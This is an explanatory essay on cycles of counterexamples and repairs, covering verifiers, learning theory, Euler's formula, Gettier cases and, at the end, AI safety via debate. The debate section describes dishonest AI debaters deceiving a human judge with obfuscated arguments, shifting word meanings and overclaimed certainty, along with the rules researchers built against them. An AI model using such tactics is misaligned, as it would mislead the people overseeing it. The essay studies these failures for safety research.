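Programs that check other programs for errors, called verifiers, can get stuck in the same way. One common kind tracks only whether certain facts about a program's variables are true, such as "x = 0", because the variables can have infinitely many exact values. It then looks for a path to an error that these facts don't rule out. If the real program could never follow that path, it is a false alarm, and the verifier adds more facts to exclude it. In terms of the game, the proposal is that the listed facts are enough to prove the program safe, and the false alarm is a counterexample. *Path Invariants* (2006) identifies as a limitation of this approach that a false alarm is a single path, which the verifier removes by adding a fact about the program's variables.

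*A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* (Jhala and McMillan, 2006) gives an example of what can go wrong. A short program copies i into x and j into y, then subtracts 1 from both x and y until x reaches 0. If i and j are equal, y should obviously be 0 too, because x and y start equal and fall together. But a typical verifier works backwards along each false alarm and collects the facts it finds.

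| Passes through the loop in the false alarm | Facts the verifier adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | i = j, x = 0, y = 0, i = 0, j = 0 |
| 1 | x = 1, y = 1, i = 1, j = 1 |
| 2 | x = 2, y = 2, i = 2, j = 2 |

The table could go on forever, because each set of facts rules out only one number of passes through the loop, and the next false alarm makes one more pass. The root cause is that the verifier has no fact relating x to y. With just i = j, x = 0 and x = y, it could prove the program correct for any number of passes. Jhala and McMillan blame the endless cycle on a "failure to generalize".

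They fix this by restricting the language of repairs. Their method excludes a false alarm by finding facts that follow from the first part of the path and contradict the rest. Usually, more than one set of facts would work. For one pass through the loop, the verifier could use x = i − 1 and y = j − 1, but for two passes it would need x = i − 2 and y = j − 2, and so on forever. So in the simplest version of the restriction, the verifier may not use any number larger than k, and k starts at 0. This rules out i − 1, so the verifier has to exclude the path with something else, such as "if i = j, then x = y". That fact holds after every pass, so the verifier finishes the proof without raising k.

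When no permitted facts exclude a false alarm, the verifier raises k by one. Jhala and McMillan prove that this procedure must succeed if suitable facts exist. Only finitely many facts are available for each k, and every round either adds a new one or raises k, so k can't stay at one value forever. If facts with numbers no larger than m are enough to prove the program correct, they are also enough to exclude every false alarm, so k never exceeds m. Adding every possible fact in turn would give the same guarantee, but the work of checking grows at least exponentially with the number of facts.

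They tried the method on 13 small C programs, written so that proving them correct required facts about loops. Two existing verifiers proved none of them correct. A third, Blast, proved 8, and on the other 5 the numbers in its facts grew without limit or towards an impractically large bound. With the restriction, Blast proved 12, each in under 30 seconds. The last program needed the fact that a variable never exceeds 200, in a form that the restriction excluded until k reached 200, so the verifier ran out of time. Because the programs were written for this test, the results are little evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary software, but they show that the restriction can remove it.

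The parent in the cake example could have used a similar restriction. If no rule may name an ingredient, all four patches are forbidden, and the parent has to think about who cuts and who chooses. But a restriction helps only if it forbids the patches and still permits a solution. ARC imposed a restriction of a sort by steering its entrants away from better training data, and most of them moved to penalties and rewards that were just as easy to patch.

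Terauchi and Unno point out in *Relaxed Stratification* that restricting the language can also slow the verifier down, because it is often hard to decide whether a suitable set of facts exists in a given finite language. They propose a looser restriction.

### Choosing better counterexamples

Even a teacher who picks counterexamples at random saves rounds compared with the unhelpful teacher. *The Power of Random Counterexamples* (Angluin and Dohrn, 2017) studies a teacher who draws each counterexample from a known distribution. A learner who guesses only members of the original class then needs at most log₂ N guesses on average for N candidates, which is 10 for 1,024. The original lock takes only about two counterexamples if all settings are equally likely to be drawn, because each wrong guess then has an even chance of revealing the right setting.

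*Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (Bhatia, 2018) gives a simpler method, in which the learner guesses the remaining candidate that agrees most with the majority vote. Each random counterexample removes at least a quarter of the candidates on average, which guarantees an average of at most about 24 rounds for 1,024 candidates. This bound is weaker than Angluin and Dohrn's but still far below 1,023 rounds. Nearly all the waste in the first lock game therefore comes from the teacher's deliberate choices, and a breaker rewarded for each counterexample would have a reason to choose the same way.

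Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, studied loops in which one program writes candidate programs and another looks for inputs on which they fail. When there are infinitely many candidates, such a loop may never settle on a correct program, so they asked whether always returning the smallest counterexample lets it solve problems that it otherwise couldn't. One might expect the smallest counterexample to be the most useful, just as knowing the lightest load that breaks a shelf is enough to know the shelf's limit.

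*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) proves that a learner can't find any more programs by always receiving the smallest counterexample. The proof treats possible behaviours of a program as numbers. If the teacher returns the number 40, the smallest counterexample is 40 or less. The learner can find it by submitting candidates that contain only the number 0, then only 1, and so on, until the teacher rejects one. It can therefore get from any counterexample to the smallest one by asking more questions. As with the lock, the learner benefits from submitting candidates that are not its best guess.

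Those extra questions take time, and the result doesn't cover speed, which Jha and Seshia left for later work in the infinite case. *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (2025) explains that the running time of L\* depends partly on the length of the longest counterexample it receives. That dependence disappears if the teacher always returns the shortest counterexample.

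Limiting where the teacher looks is more harmful. Jha and Seshia prove that a learner can solve strictly fewer problems if the teacher never returns a counterexample above some fixed size. They also consider a teacher who checks only cases smaller than the largest correct example so far, much as engineers may simulate a new design only for as long as known good runs last. If the correct set is all numbers up to some limit, and the learner's guess also includes larger numbers, this teacher never finds a counterexample because every wrong number is larger than every correct example.

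The second limit can even help a learner with a small memory. The size of the counterexamples the teacher can return shows how large the earlier correct examples were, which lets the learner reconstruct examples it has forgotten. A learner with unlimited memory gains nothing from this.

### What the model leaves out

The counts for the locks and the shelf depend on a fixed class of hypotheses that contains the right answer. Angluin assumes that the learner's language can express the unknown set. She says the choice of language is crucial to success but leaves it aside. In research, making this choice is often most of the work. Nobody can calculate log₂ N for the ways to elicit latent knowledge, and a researcher who thinks of a new kind of proposal changes N.

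If a finite class doesn't contain the answer, the learner eventually finds out, because the counterexamples eliminate every candidate. The learner can't find out this way if the class is infinite. Jhala and McMillan's verifier has this problem with a program that sets every entry of an array to zero and then checks them all. The proof needs a statement about all entries at once, which their basic method can't produce, so raising k never helps.

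The model also assumes that every counterexample is valid. The halving algorithm depends heavily on this assumption because it discards at least half its hypotheses after each reply. If someone misreads the scale and reports that 500 kilograms broke the shelf when it didn't, the learner permanently discards every limit of 500 or more, which may include the right one. Alignment researchers often can't tell whether a counterexample is valid. Christiano had to replace his story about an AI that simulates atoms, and ARC didn't know whether an efficient code for hidden messages existed.

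The teacher's "yes" is just as hard to get. Angluin doubts that a human expert could reliably confirm that a whole hypothesis is correct. She suggests testing it on random cases that the expert classifies one at a time. If a hypothesis is wrong on at least 1% of cases, it has less than a 1% chance of passing 500 independent random tests. This works as a held-out test if the learner hasn't already used those cases. But a hypothesis that passes may still fail on rare cases, which also count under the worst-case standard. The test also needs an expert who can classify each case correctly, which nobody can do for the vault once the tampering is good enough.

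## Euler's formula and the definition of knowledge: two long series of counterexamples

Angluin's learner doesn't need an argument for its hypotheses, so a counterexample can only remove candidates. A builder who has an argument for a proposal can learn more from a counterexample. If the proposal fails in some case, a step of the argument must fail there too, and that step may contain the root cause. Mathematicians had such an argument for most of the time they were finding exceptions to Euler's formula for solids, but philosophers had none when they began finding exceptions to the usual definition of knowledge. After more than sixty years, philosophers still haven't agreed on a replacement.

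### Cauchy's proof

In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler also checked prisms and pyramids, and the formula held.

Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed a proof of Euler's formula in 1811. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) built a classroom dialogue around it in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*. The teacher and pupils repeat the arguments of real mathematicians, whom Lakatos identifies in footnotes.

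The three-step proof treats the cube as hollow, with a thin rubber skin. First, cutting out one face and stretching the rest flat changes only F, so V − E + F drops from 2 to 1 (8 − 12 + 5). Next, drawing diagonals until every region is a triangle adds one edge and one face per diagonal, so the total is still 1 (8 − 17 + 10). Finally, the triangles are removed one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total stays the same. The last triangle has a total of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the flattened cube's total was also 1, and restoring the missing face makes it 2.

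A pupil objects to the last step, because taking a triangle from the middle removes a face but no edge or corner. The teacher admits this and limits the claim to triangles on the boundary. The pupil then finds an order in which removing the eighth boundary triangle splits the network in two and changes the total. The teacher now claims only that some suitable order exists. That claim is true for any network that the first two steps can produce, and a mathematician eventually proved it, so the cycle did not stall, although its start looks like that of one that would. The objections also don't count against the formula itself, since a cube still gives 2 even if someone removes the triangles in the wrong order.

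### Solids that break the formula

Simon Lhuilier found more serious counterexamples in 1812–13. A friend's mineral collection included crystals enclosed in transparent crystals, which gave him the idea of a cube with a smaller cubical cavity. The outer and inner surfaces have 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces in all, so the total is 4. Lhuilier also described a picture frame. If its four bars meet in diagonal joints, it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so the total is 0.

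One pupil in Lakatos's dialogue wants to give up the formula at once, which Lakatos calls the method of surrender. Another, Delta, denies that the solids that violate the formula are polyhedra, and changes the definition of a polyhedron each time someone produces a new counterexample.

| Counterexample | V − E + F | Delta's addition to the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubical cavity | 4 | A polyhedron is a surface, so this is two polyhedra |
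| Two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) that share an edge | 3 | Exactly two faces meet at each edge |
| Two tetrahedra that share only a corner | 3 | One can cross from any face to any other without passing through a corner |
| Picture frame | 0 | Through every point in space, some plane cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon |

Lakatos calls this monster-barring. Each addition is a patch that excludes the latest counterexample, and the patches have nothing else in common. The mathematician Ernest de Jonquières actually proposed the last one in 1890, and Lakatos points out that it also excludes some dented solids for which the formula works. A pupil who has lost patience with Delta suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. No counterexample could then exist, but the formula would no longer provide any information about solids. Richard Baltzer had seriously suggested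 much the same thing in 1860.

In the continuation, *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, other pupils take the awkward solids more seriously. Beta accepts them as genuine exceptions and limits the formula to polyhedra without cavities, tunnels or "multiple structure". Lakatos calls this exception-barring. It is more honest than redefining "polyhedron", but Beta cannot tell when the list of exceptions is complete. Lhuilier thought his own list was complete, but he had missed the joined tetrahedra, which Johann Hessel noticed twenty years later.

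Beta then retreats to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The formula holds for all of these, but convexity isn't the reason. An octahedron has 6 corners, 12 edges and 8 faces. Pushing one corner inwards makes it non-convex but doesn't change these numbers.

A pupil called Rho defends the formula by counting again. His example is a star-shaped solid that Johannes Kepler called the urchin. If each face is a five-pointed star that passes through its neighbours, the urchin has 12 corners, 30 edges and 12 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces gives −6. Rho sees 60 small triangles instead, with 90 edges and 32 corners, which gives 2. Lakatos calls this monster-adjustment. Both counts are correct, so Rho needs a reason to prefer his own other than that it rescues the formula. Louis Poinsot announced in 1809 that the urchin breaks the formula, but in 1858 he announced that the formula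 holds for every polyhedron, including star-shaped ones.

### Finding the step that fails

The teacher instead asks which step of the proof each counterexample violates. The first step removes a face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, which works only if the surface would inflate into a ball. The picture frame fails this step because it would inflate into a ring. The cube with a cavity and the joined tetrahedra fail it too. The teacher therefore adds the condition that the surface can be flattened once a face is removed. This condition covers every row of Delta's table, although the teacher wrote it with only the frame in mind.

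A pupil answers with a small cube in the middle of a larger cube's top face. This solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces is 3. It flattens without difficulty, but the second step fails. The visible part of the top face is a ring around the small cube, and a line from the inner square to the outer one doesn't cut the ring in two, so it adds an edge without adding a face. Beta guesses that the missing condition is "all faces are triangles", which would exclude even the ordinary cube. The teacher's version requires only that a diagonal always cuts a face into two pieces.

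Lakatos calls this method lemma-incorporation because the failed assumption (the lemma) becomes a condition of the theorem. Unlike Beta's list, it requires the prover to work out exactly which assumptions the proof uses.

The two conditions also lead to an explanation of the wrong totals. Sawing through the picture frame at one of its diagonal joints duplicates the four corners and four edges along the cut, which leaves the total unchanged. But the sawn ends are two new faces, so the total rises by 2. The frame is now a bent bar, which inflates into a ball and has a total of 2, so its total before the cut must have been 0. The counts agree, with 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 before the cut and 20 − 36 + 18 = 2 after it.

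The same reasoning works for every tunnel. A connected surface with g tunnels has a total of 2 − 2g if none of its faces is a ring. A cavity adds a separate surface with its own total of 2, so the hollow cube has a total of 4. Each simple ring-shaped face adds 1, so the small cube on the large one has a total of 3. The urchin also fits, because twelve pentagons joined in the pattern of its stars form a surface with four tunnels, and 2 − 8 = −6.

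The total therefore depends on how a surface is connected, not on its exact shape. This makes it a topological property, meaning one that survives stretching and bending. The root cause of the exceptions was the assumption that every polyhedron has a surface like a ball's and faces without holes. Once mathematicians could state that assumption, they could treat the monsters as ordinary examples and predict their totals.

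### How much the proof helped

Real mathematicians took far longer than the pupils to find the hidden assumption in Cauchy's proof. The proof and Lhuilier's exceptions appeared within about two years of each other. Lhuilier's memoir had a different proof in one part and the exceptions in another, with no connection between them. According to Lakatos, J. C. Becker was the first to point out Cauchy's assumption, in 1869. Becker had been reading Bernhard Riemann's work on how surfaces are connected. Mathematicians could have found the assumption by examining Cauchy's proof, but hardly anyone did so for more than fifty years, and the idea that finally helped came partly from another branch of mathematics.

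*Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) raises a related doubt. It accepts that the formula picked out something worth naming, the polyhedra whose surfaces are topologically spheres, but objects to crediting Lakatos's method of proofs and refutations with such changes. Becker's reading supports the objection. Still, the method explains why Becker's discovery settled so many exceptions together, which a longer list of exceptions could not have done.

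Lemma-incorporation can stall as well. A pupil puts forward a cylinder, which has three faces, two circular edges and no corners, so its total is 1. It meets the teacher's conditions as literally stated. It flattens if one removes the bottom, and because it has no corners, it has no diagonals that could fail to cut a face. Alpha, who had lost patience with Delta, insists that everybody took the missing conditions for granted. Other pupils taunt him for producing "hidden" conditions much as Delta produced definitions. One pupil notes that the condition "all polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would also exclude the cylinder, though it would exclude the cube too. Alpha foresees an endless supply of odder counterexamples and more trivial conditions.

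The pupils' best safeguard is to require that a new condition come from the proof and not merely exclude the counterexample. Lakatos later proposed a related test for whole research programmes. The cylinder can easily be made to fit Euler's formula. Its curved side is a ring, which a straight seam from top to bottom opens out. The seam adds one edge and a corner at each end, so the cylinder has 2 corners, 3 edges and 3 faces, and 2 − 3 + 3 = 2.

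### Gettier's two cases

A lucky guess isn't knowledge, even if it's right. The traditional definition excludes guesses by requiring a good reason for the belief: you know something if it is true, you believe it, and you are justified in believing it. In the three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) described two cases that meet these conditions but don't seem to be knowledge.

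In one of them, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket, which he hasn't counted. His conclusion is true and he has good reasons for it, but those reasons are about Jones.

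In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where his friend Brown is, but picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. That follows, since "A or B" is true whenever A is. Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, and Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona.

Gettier assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that a person is justified in believing whatever they correctly deduce from a justified belief. Both assumptions are hard to give up. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* notes that he wasn't the first to produce such cases, but his paper was the one that persuaded people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all specialists agreed that the traditional definition had failed. Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*,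 recalls that the philosopher David Lewis named only two possible examples of a conclusive refutation in philosophy, Gettier's and Kurt Gödel's.

### The main repairs

Both of Smith's conclusions rest on something false, that Jones will get the job in one case and that Jones owns a Ford in the other. Michael Clark proposed in the same year that knowledge must not depend on false grounds, which blocks both cases. *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (Zagzebski, 1994) retells a case that it doesn't block. You are driving through a district where people have put up three fake barn fronts for every real barn to look prosperous. By chance you look at a real one and think "That's a fine barn". You simply saw the barn and didn't infer this from anything false. Yet you would have thought the same about any of the fakes, so most philosophers say that you don't know. A defender can reply that you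 were tacitly assuming that things around here that look like barns are barns. But if every unspoken assumption counts as a ground, very few people know very much.

Alvin Goldman suggested in 1967 that the fact must be causally connected to the belief in the right way. Brown's being in Barcelona has nothing to do with why Smith believes his "either … or" statement, so Smith doesn't know it. The barn example is a counterexample to this repair too, because the real barn does cause your belief, by reflecting light into your eyes. In 1976 Goldman used the example against his own theory and credited it to Carl Ginet.

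Other philosophers required that there be no defeater, meaning no truth that would undermine your belief if you learned it. "Most of the barns here are fake" is a defeater, so this condition gives the right answer in the barn case. But it also excludes some cases of knowledge. In a case by Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson (1969), you see Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to you, his mother has said that Tom was thousands of miles away and that his identical twin was in the library. The fact that she said this is a defeater, because learning it would undermine your belief. But she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin, so surely you knew all along that Tom took the book.

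The obvious response is to count only some truths as defeaters. Zagzebski describes a doctor who diagnoses a virus because her patient has every symptom of it and very high levels of antibodies to it. All her evidence is true, and nothing she could readily find out counts against the diagnosis. But a different, unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection because of a quirk in the patient's biochemistry. The diagnosis would be false, except that the patient has also just caught the diagnosed virus, too recently for it to have had any effect. So the diagnosis is true, but the doctor doesn't know it.

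Robert Nozick's condition of 1981, usually called sensitivity, rules out knowledge in both the barn case and the doctor case. It requires that if the statement were false, you wouldn't believe it. The doctor would have made the same diagnosis without the new infection. Saul Kripke replied by changing the barn case. Suppose the locals can't build red fakes, and you are looking at a real red barn. If it weren't there, you wouldn't believe that you saw a red barn, so by this condition you know that it is a red barn. But there might have been a white fake in its place, and you would still have believed that you saw a barn, so you don't know that it is a barn. Nozick had already granted that we can fail to know what follows from things we know, but this example makes that very hard to accept.

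### Zagzebski's recipe

Philosophers had been repairing the definition of knowledge and finding new counterexamples for thirty years when Linda Zagzebski wrote a paper explaining how to produce the next counterexample without waiting for the next repair. Her method works on any definition that adds to true belief a further condition that usually leads to the truth but doesn't guarantee it. There must then be a case in which someone meets the condition but, through bad luck, believes something false. The counterexample adds to that case a second piece of luck, unrelated to the person's reasons, that makes the belief true after all. The person's justification is just as good as before, but the belief is true only by accident.

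She tries the recipe on Alvin Plantinga's theory, then new, which requires faculties that work properly in a suitable environment. In dim light, Mary sees a man in her husband's usual chair and takes him for her husband, whom she has seen there many times. The man is her husband's brother, who she has good reason to think is in Australia. Her eyes are working as well as they normally do, so her belief that her husband is in the living room meets Plantinga's condition but is false. If her husband is also in the room, on the other side where she can't see him, her belief is true, but she doesn't know that he is there.

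The recipe also works on a repair that nobody has proposed. Suppose knowledge required two independent, careful witnesses. Two strangers each tell you that a bridge is shut, but both have confused it with the next bridge along. The council happens to have closed yours an hour ago, so your belief is true only by luck. Someone repairing the definition might add that witnesses must not confuse bridges, but the next pair will make some other mistake. Zagzebski argues that the counterexamples can't end as long as a belief can meet the condition and still be false. A condition that ruled out every possible mistake would avoid this, because it would guarantee truth.

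She traces the trouble to the fact that justification only requires using a method that usually leads to the truth, while knowledge requires that the method lead to the truth this time. Most of the repairs raised the standard for the method, and any standard short of perfection leaves room for the same two accidents.

This is a good candidate for a root cause, since one short argument replaces an endless supply of variants, but it doesn't explain the whole series. The recipe needs a false belief that satisfies the proposed condition, and no false belief can satisfy Goldman's or Nozick's. Goldman's condition requires the fact believed to cause the belief, and if the belief is false, there is no such fact. Nozick's requires that the person wouldn't believe the claim if it were false, so anyone who believes a false claim fails it. Both conditions still have counterexamples, the barns for Goldman's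 and the red barn for Nozick's.

Closing the gap between justification and truth isn't enough to define knowledge. Suppose we call a belief "sound" if it is both justified and true. A sound belief can never be false, but Smith's belief about the coins is sound and still isn't knowledge. It seems that a belief must also be true *because of* the way the person arrived at it, and this "because" is hard to spell out. The driver's belief seems to meet this condition, since there is a barn and the driver sees it. Zagzebski's recipe therefore gives the root cause of one large family of counterexamples, but cases like the driver's need a further explanation.

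*게티어 사례와 게티어식 인식적 행운* (2015), a Korean article on Gettier cases and luck, goes further, arguing that the recipe is neither necessary nor sufficient for making such cases because it misdescribes the kind of luck they involve.

Zagzebski sees three ways to escape the counterexamples. Justification could guarantee truth, which very few philosophers accept, because people can be justified and wrong. Justification and truth could be almost unrelated, in which case knowledge is largely luck anyway and there is little reason to deny that Smith has it. Or the definition could mention luck itself. This third option seems the most sensible, but it requires someone to say which luck matters without first deciding who knows what. Otherwise the definition would be like Baltzer's definition of a polyhedron, correct about every case but no help in settling a disputed one.

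### Three replies

Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) rejects the assumption behind all these repairs, that knowledge consists of belief plus separate ingredients. Everything red is coloured, but nobody can say what, other than redness, to add to "coloured" to get "red". Knowledge may likewise require belief and truth without being a combination of them and something else. Williamson therefore starts from knowledge and uses it to explain other things, such as evidence, which he identifies with what a person knows.

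Decades of failed definitions make this plausible but don't prove it, since the geometers also went decades without noticing what was already available to them. Williamson's approach differs somewhat from Lakatos's method of surrender, because he gives up the definition but makes new claims that critics can attack. They have done so, for instance, by asking whether a justified false belief can ever be evidence.

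In *What Good are Counterexamples?*, Weatherson (2003) asks whether Gettier's counterexamples should have overturned the traditional definition of knowledge. People once felt sure that whales were fish, and they gave up that judgement for a better classification. In ethics, a clash with intuition counts against a theory but isn't enough to refute it. He proposes to judge a theory by how many of our intuitions it respects, whether its other consequences are acceptable, whether it picks out something important, and how simple it is. The traditional definition does badly on the first test but may beat its rivals on the rest. He thinks it possible, "although perhaps not likely", that we should keep it and conclude that Smith, the man in Gettier's cases, does know.

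This could turn into monster-barring, but Weatherson counts each rejected case against the theory. A theory that goes against nearly all our judgements is false, and a builder who rejects a judgement does better by explaining why the mistake is so tempting. Counterexamples also count for less if they are fantastic or obscure. That might help the builder dismiss a county full of fake barns, but it helps much less with Mary, who has only mistaken one brother for another in a dim room.

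A more modest reply is that the work taught philosophers something even though no definition survived. McGinn says in *Is Knowledge True Justified Belief?* that the original definition still connects knowledge with truth and justification and is good enough for most practical purposes. The same can be said of the repairs, which also taught something. The barn example showed that whether you know something can depend on surroundings you never notice. The Grabit case separated truths that reveal a weakness in your evidence from truths that would only mislead you. Kripke's red barn showed a drawback of accepting that knowledge doesn't always survive deduction. None of these is a variant of the coins in Smith's pocket, so the cycle made some progress, even though many individual rounds made none.

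### What a proof adds

Mathematicians could usually agree on the total for a proposed counterexample. The frame's total is 0 whether or not anyone calls it a polyhedron, and even the dispute over the urchin was about which faces to count. In the philosophical case, the evidence against the definition is itself a judgement, that Smith doesn't know, so people can question that judgement as well as the definition, as Weatherson does.

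The larger difference is that Cauchy's proof divided the formula into a few claims that people could check separately, so a solid that broke the formula had to violate at least one of them. The definition of knowledge had no such argument behind it. The counterexamples met all three of its conditions, and philosophers had no way to tell what a fourth should do. They prohibited whatever was odd about the latest case, such as a false premise or a missing cause. Zagzebski made progress by studying how the counterexamples were constructed instead, and she found an argument that applied to all definitions of a certain form. Philosophers could then see which repairs would fail before anyone had thought of a counterexample.

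The picture frame comes close to a Gettier case if it is made in one piece, without diagonal joints. It then has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces, so the total is 2, as Euler's formula predicts. The tunnel lowers the total by 2, and the ring-shaped faces at the front and back each raise it by 1, but anyone who just counts will take the frame as support for the formula. A geometer can work out these effects before anyone builds the frame. Philosophers can describe the two accidents in Smith's case just as clearly, but for a case like the barns they still have to ask each other whether it feels like knowledge.

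## AI safety via debate: one counterexample and its repairs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed supervising AI systems by having two of them argue about a question while a person who knows less than either decides who won. Each system tries to expose the false step in the other's argument. This relies on being able to find that step, as a geometer could by going through Cauchy's proof when a solid violated Euler's formula. By the end of 2020, researchers had a counterexample in which both systems know that an argument is wrong somewhere, but neither can find the place. Researchers have since proposed several versions of debate meant to deal with it.

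### Two debaters and a weak judge

Both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks whoever said the most useful true thing. In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of passports, because each debater had a reason to mention what the other had left out. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best way to win.

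A debate can also be far shorter than a full check of the answer. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She must say how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 170, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime.

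Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half of the range is wrong, whereas a real debater might not.

The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" avoided this difficulty. The judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The liar had to choose a false digit in advance, and without that rule accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The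 debaters couldn't falsify the pixels, and the game was short enough for a search program to play it well, so the honest side rarely faced an argument too big to examine.

### Faults that a change of rules removed

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in all the roles. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a loop much like the builder–breaker game, in which the team ran debates, looked for dishonest strategies that won, changed the rules to stop them and ran more debates. The questions were physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Early debates in free text didn't work reliably, even when smart judges spent about an hour on them.

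Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list the faults they found and the rules they added. These are some of them.

| What the dishonest debater could do | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer away from weak points | Each round continues with one claim and one objection to it |
| Change what a word meant | The opponent can question a copy of the debater from the moment of the statement |
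| Make true claims that together gave a false impression | The debaters can also argue about whether the claims support the answer |
| Return to the same question forever | Choosing where the debate goes next costs points |
| Claim too much certainty | Debaters score by the accuracy of their probabilities |

The first repair made the second fault worse, because a debater who had to defend one specific claim could reinterpret it. Suppose Alice says that there are five primes up to 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. She can list 2, 3 and 5 if Bob challenges the first count, and 5 and 7 if he challenges the second. Under the new rule, called cross-examination, Bob asks a saved copy of Alice whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which count he plans to attack. If it says no, the second count is wrong. If it says yes, either the first count is wrong or the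 ranges overlap.

Human debaters can't copy themselves, so the team approximated cross-examination with teammates or by going back and replaying part of the debate. Still, cross-examination is more than a patch, because it stops debaters from reinterpreting a claim later. It therefore also works on ambiguous words that nobody has thought of yet, at least if the debate has room to clarify them.

The new scoring rule also addresses a general cause, which is that counting only wins rewards exaggeration. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% gives the better-looking answer 98% of the time. The new rule penalizes that debater so heavily in the other 2% of cases that an honest answer of 98% scores better on average.

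### An error that nobody can find

None of these rules helped against what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a few false steps, where both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which steps are false. Barnes and Christiano give an example from logic that shows how to build one on purpose.

Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in logic. So exactly one claim is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice then defends each claim in the same way, using new statements, which gives four claims, one of them false. After 20 levels there are 1,048,576 claims, only one of them false.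 If Bob picks one at random, it will almost certainly be true.

The same thing happened in ordinary language. In one of the 2019 debates, about how far water squirts from two pipes, Elizabeth Barnes played both sides. She knew the dishonest answer had to be wrong if one ignored friction, because it would allow a perpetual motion machine. But she couldn't find the mistake in the dishonest side's argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

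The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments can also be long and fail if a single step is wrong. When the honest debater makes such an argument, the dishonest debater can say, just as Bob does, that there must be a mistake somewhere. A judge who believes any argument in which nobody finds a flaw will accept obfuscated arguments, but a judge who rejects any argument the opponent says is flawed will reject honest ones too.

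Barnes and Christiano had no repair. They concluded that debate can support an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. A reader suggested in the comments that both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance and quote from each other's. The reply was that this works only if the arguments are short enough to write out.

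### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a protocol of that type. Alice writes out every step in a form that people can judge, Bob checks the steps, and the judge looks only at the step Bob disputes. Bob has time to check everything Alice had time to write, so he can't miss an error for lack of computing power. The protocol is doubly efficient because the honest debater needs little more effort than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the computation. For a legal contract, a person would read a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

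People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so another version of the protocol treats each human judgement as a probability. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate it in detail. At each step Alice gives the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. The debaters then draw the bit using random numbers from both sides, so that neither can fix the result. Bob can stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability. If he does, the judge collects r independent samples for that step and sides with Bob if Alice was off by at least 1/(4d), where

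d = 150K, rounded up, and r = 192d² log 100.

K measures how fragile the computation is. If the probability of each human judgement changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kε. The formulas don't include the length of the computation, but r is still about 20 million when K is 1, using natural logarithms. Researchers often don't try to keep such constants small in proofs like this. The growth with K is harder to avoid, since estimating a probability to within 1/K takes roughly K² samples. If an answer depends on 1,000 judgements all being "yes", K can be about 1,000. The theorem therefore guarantees little for long arguments that one wrong judgement can ruin.

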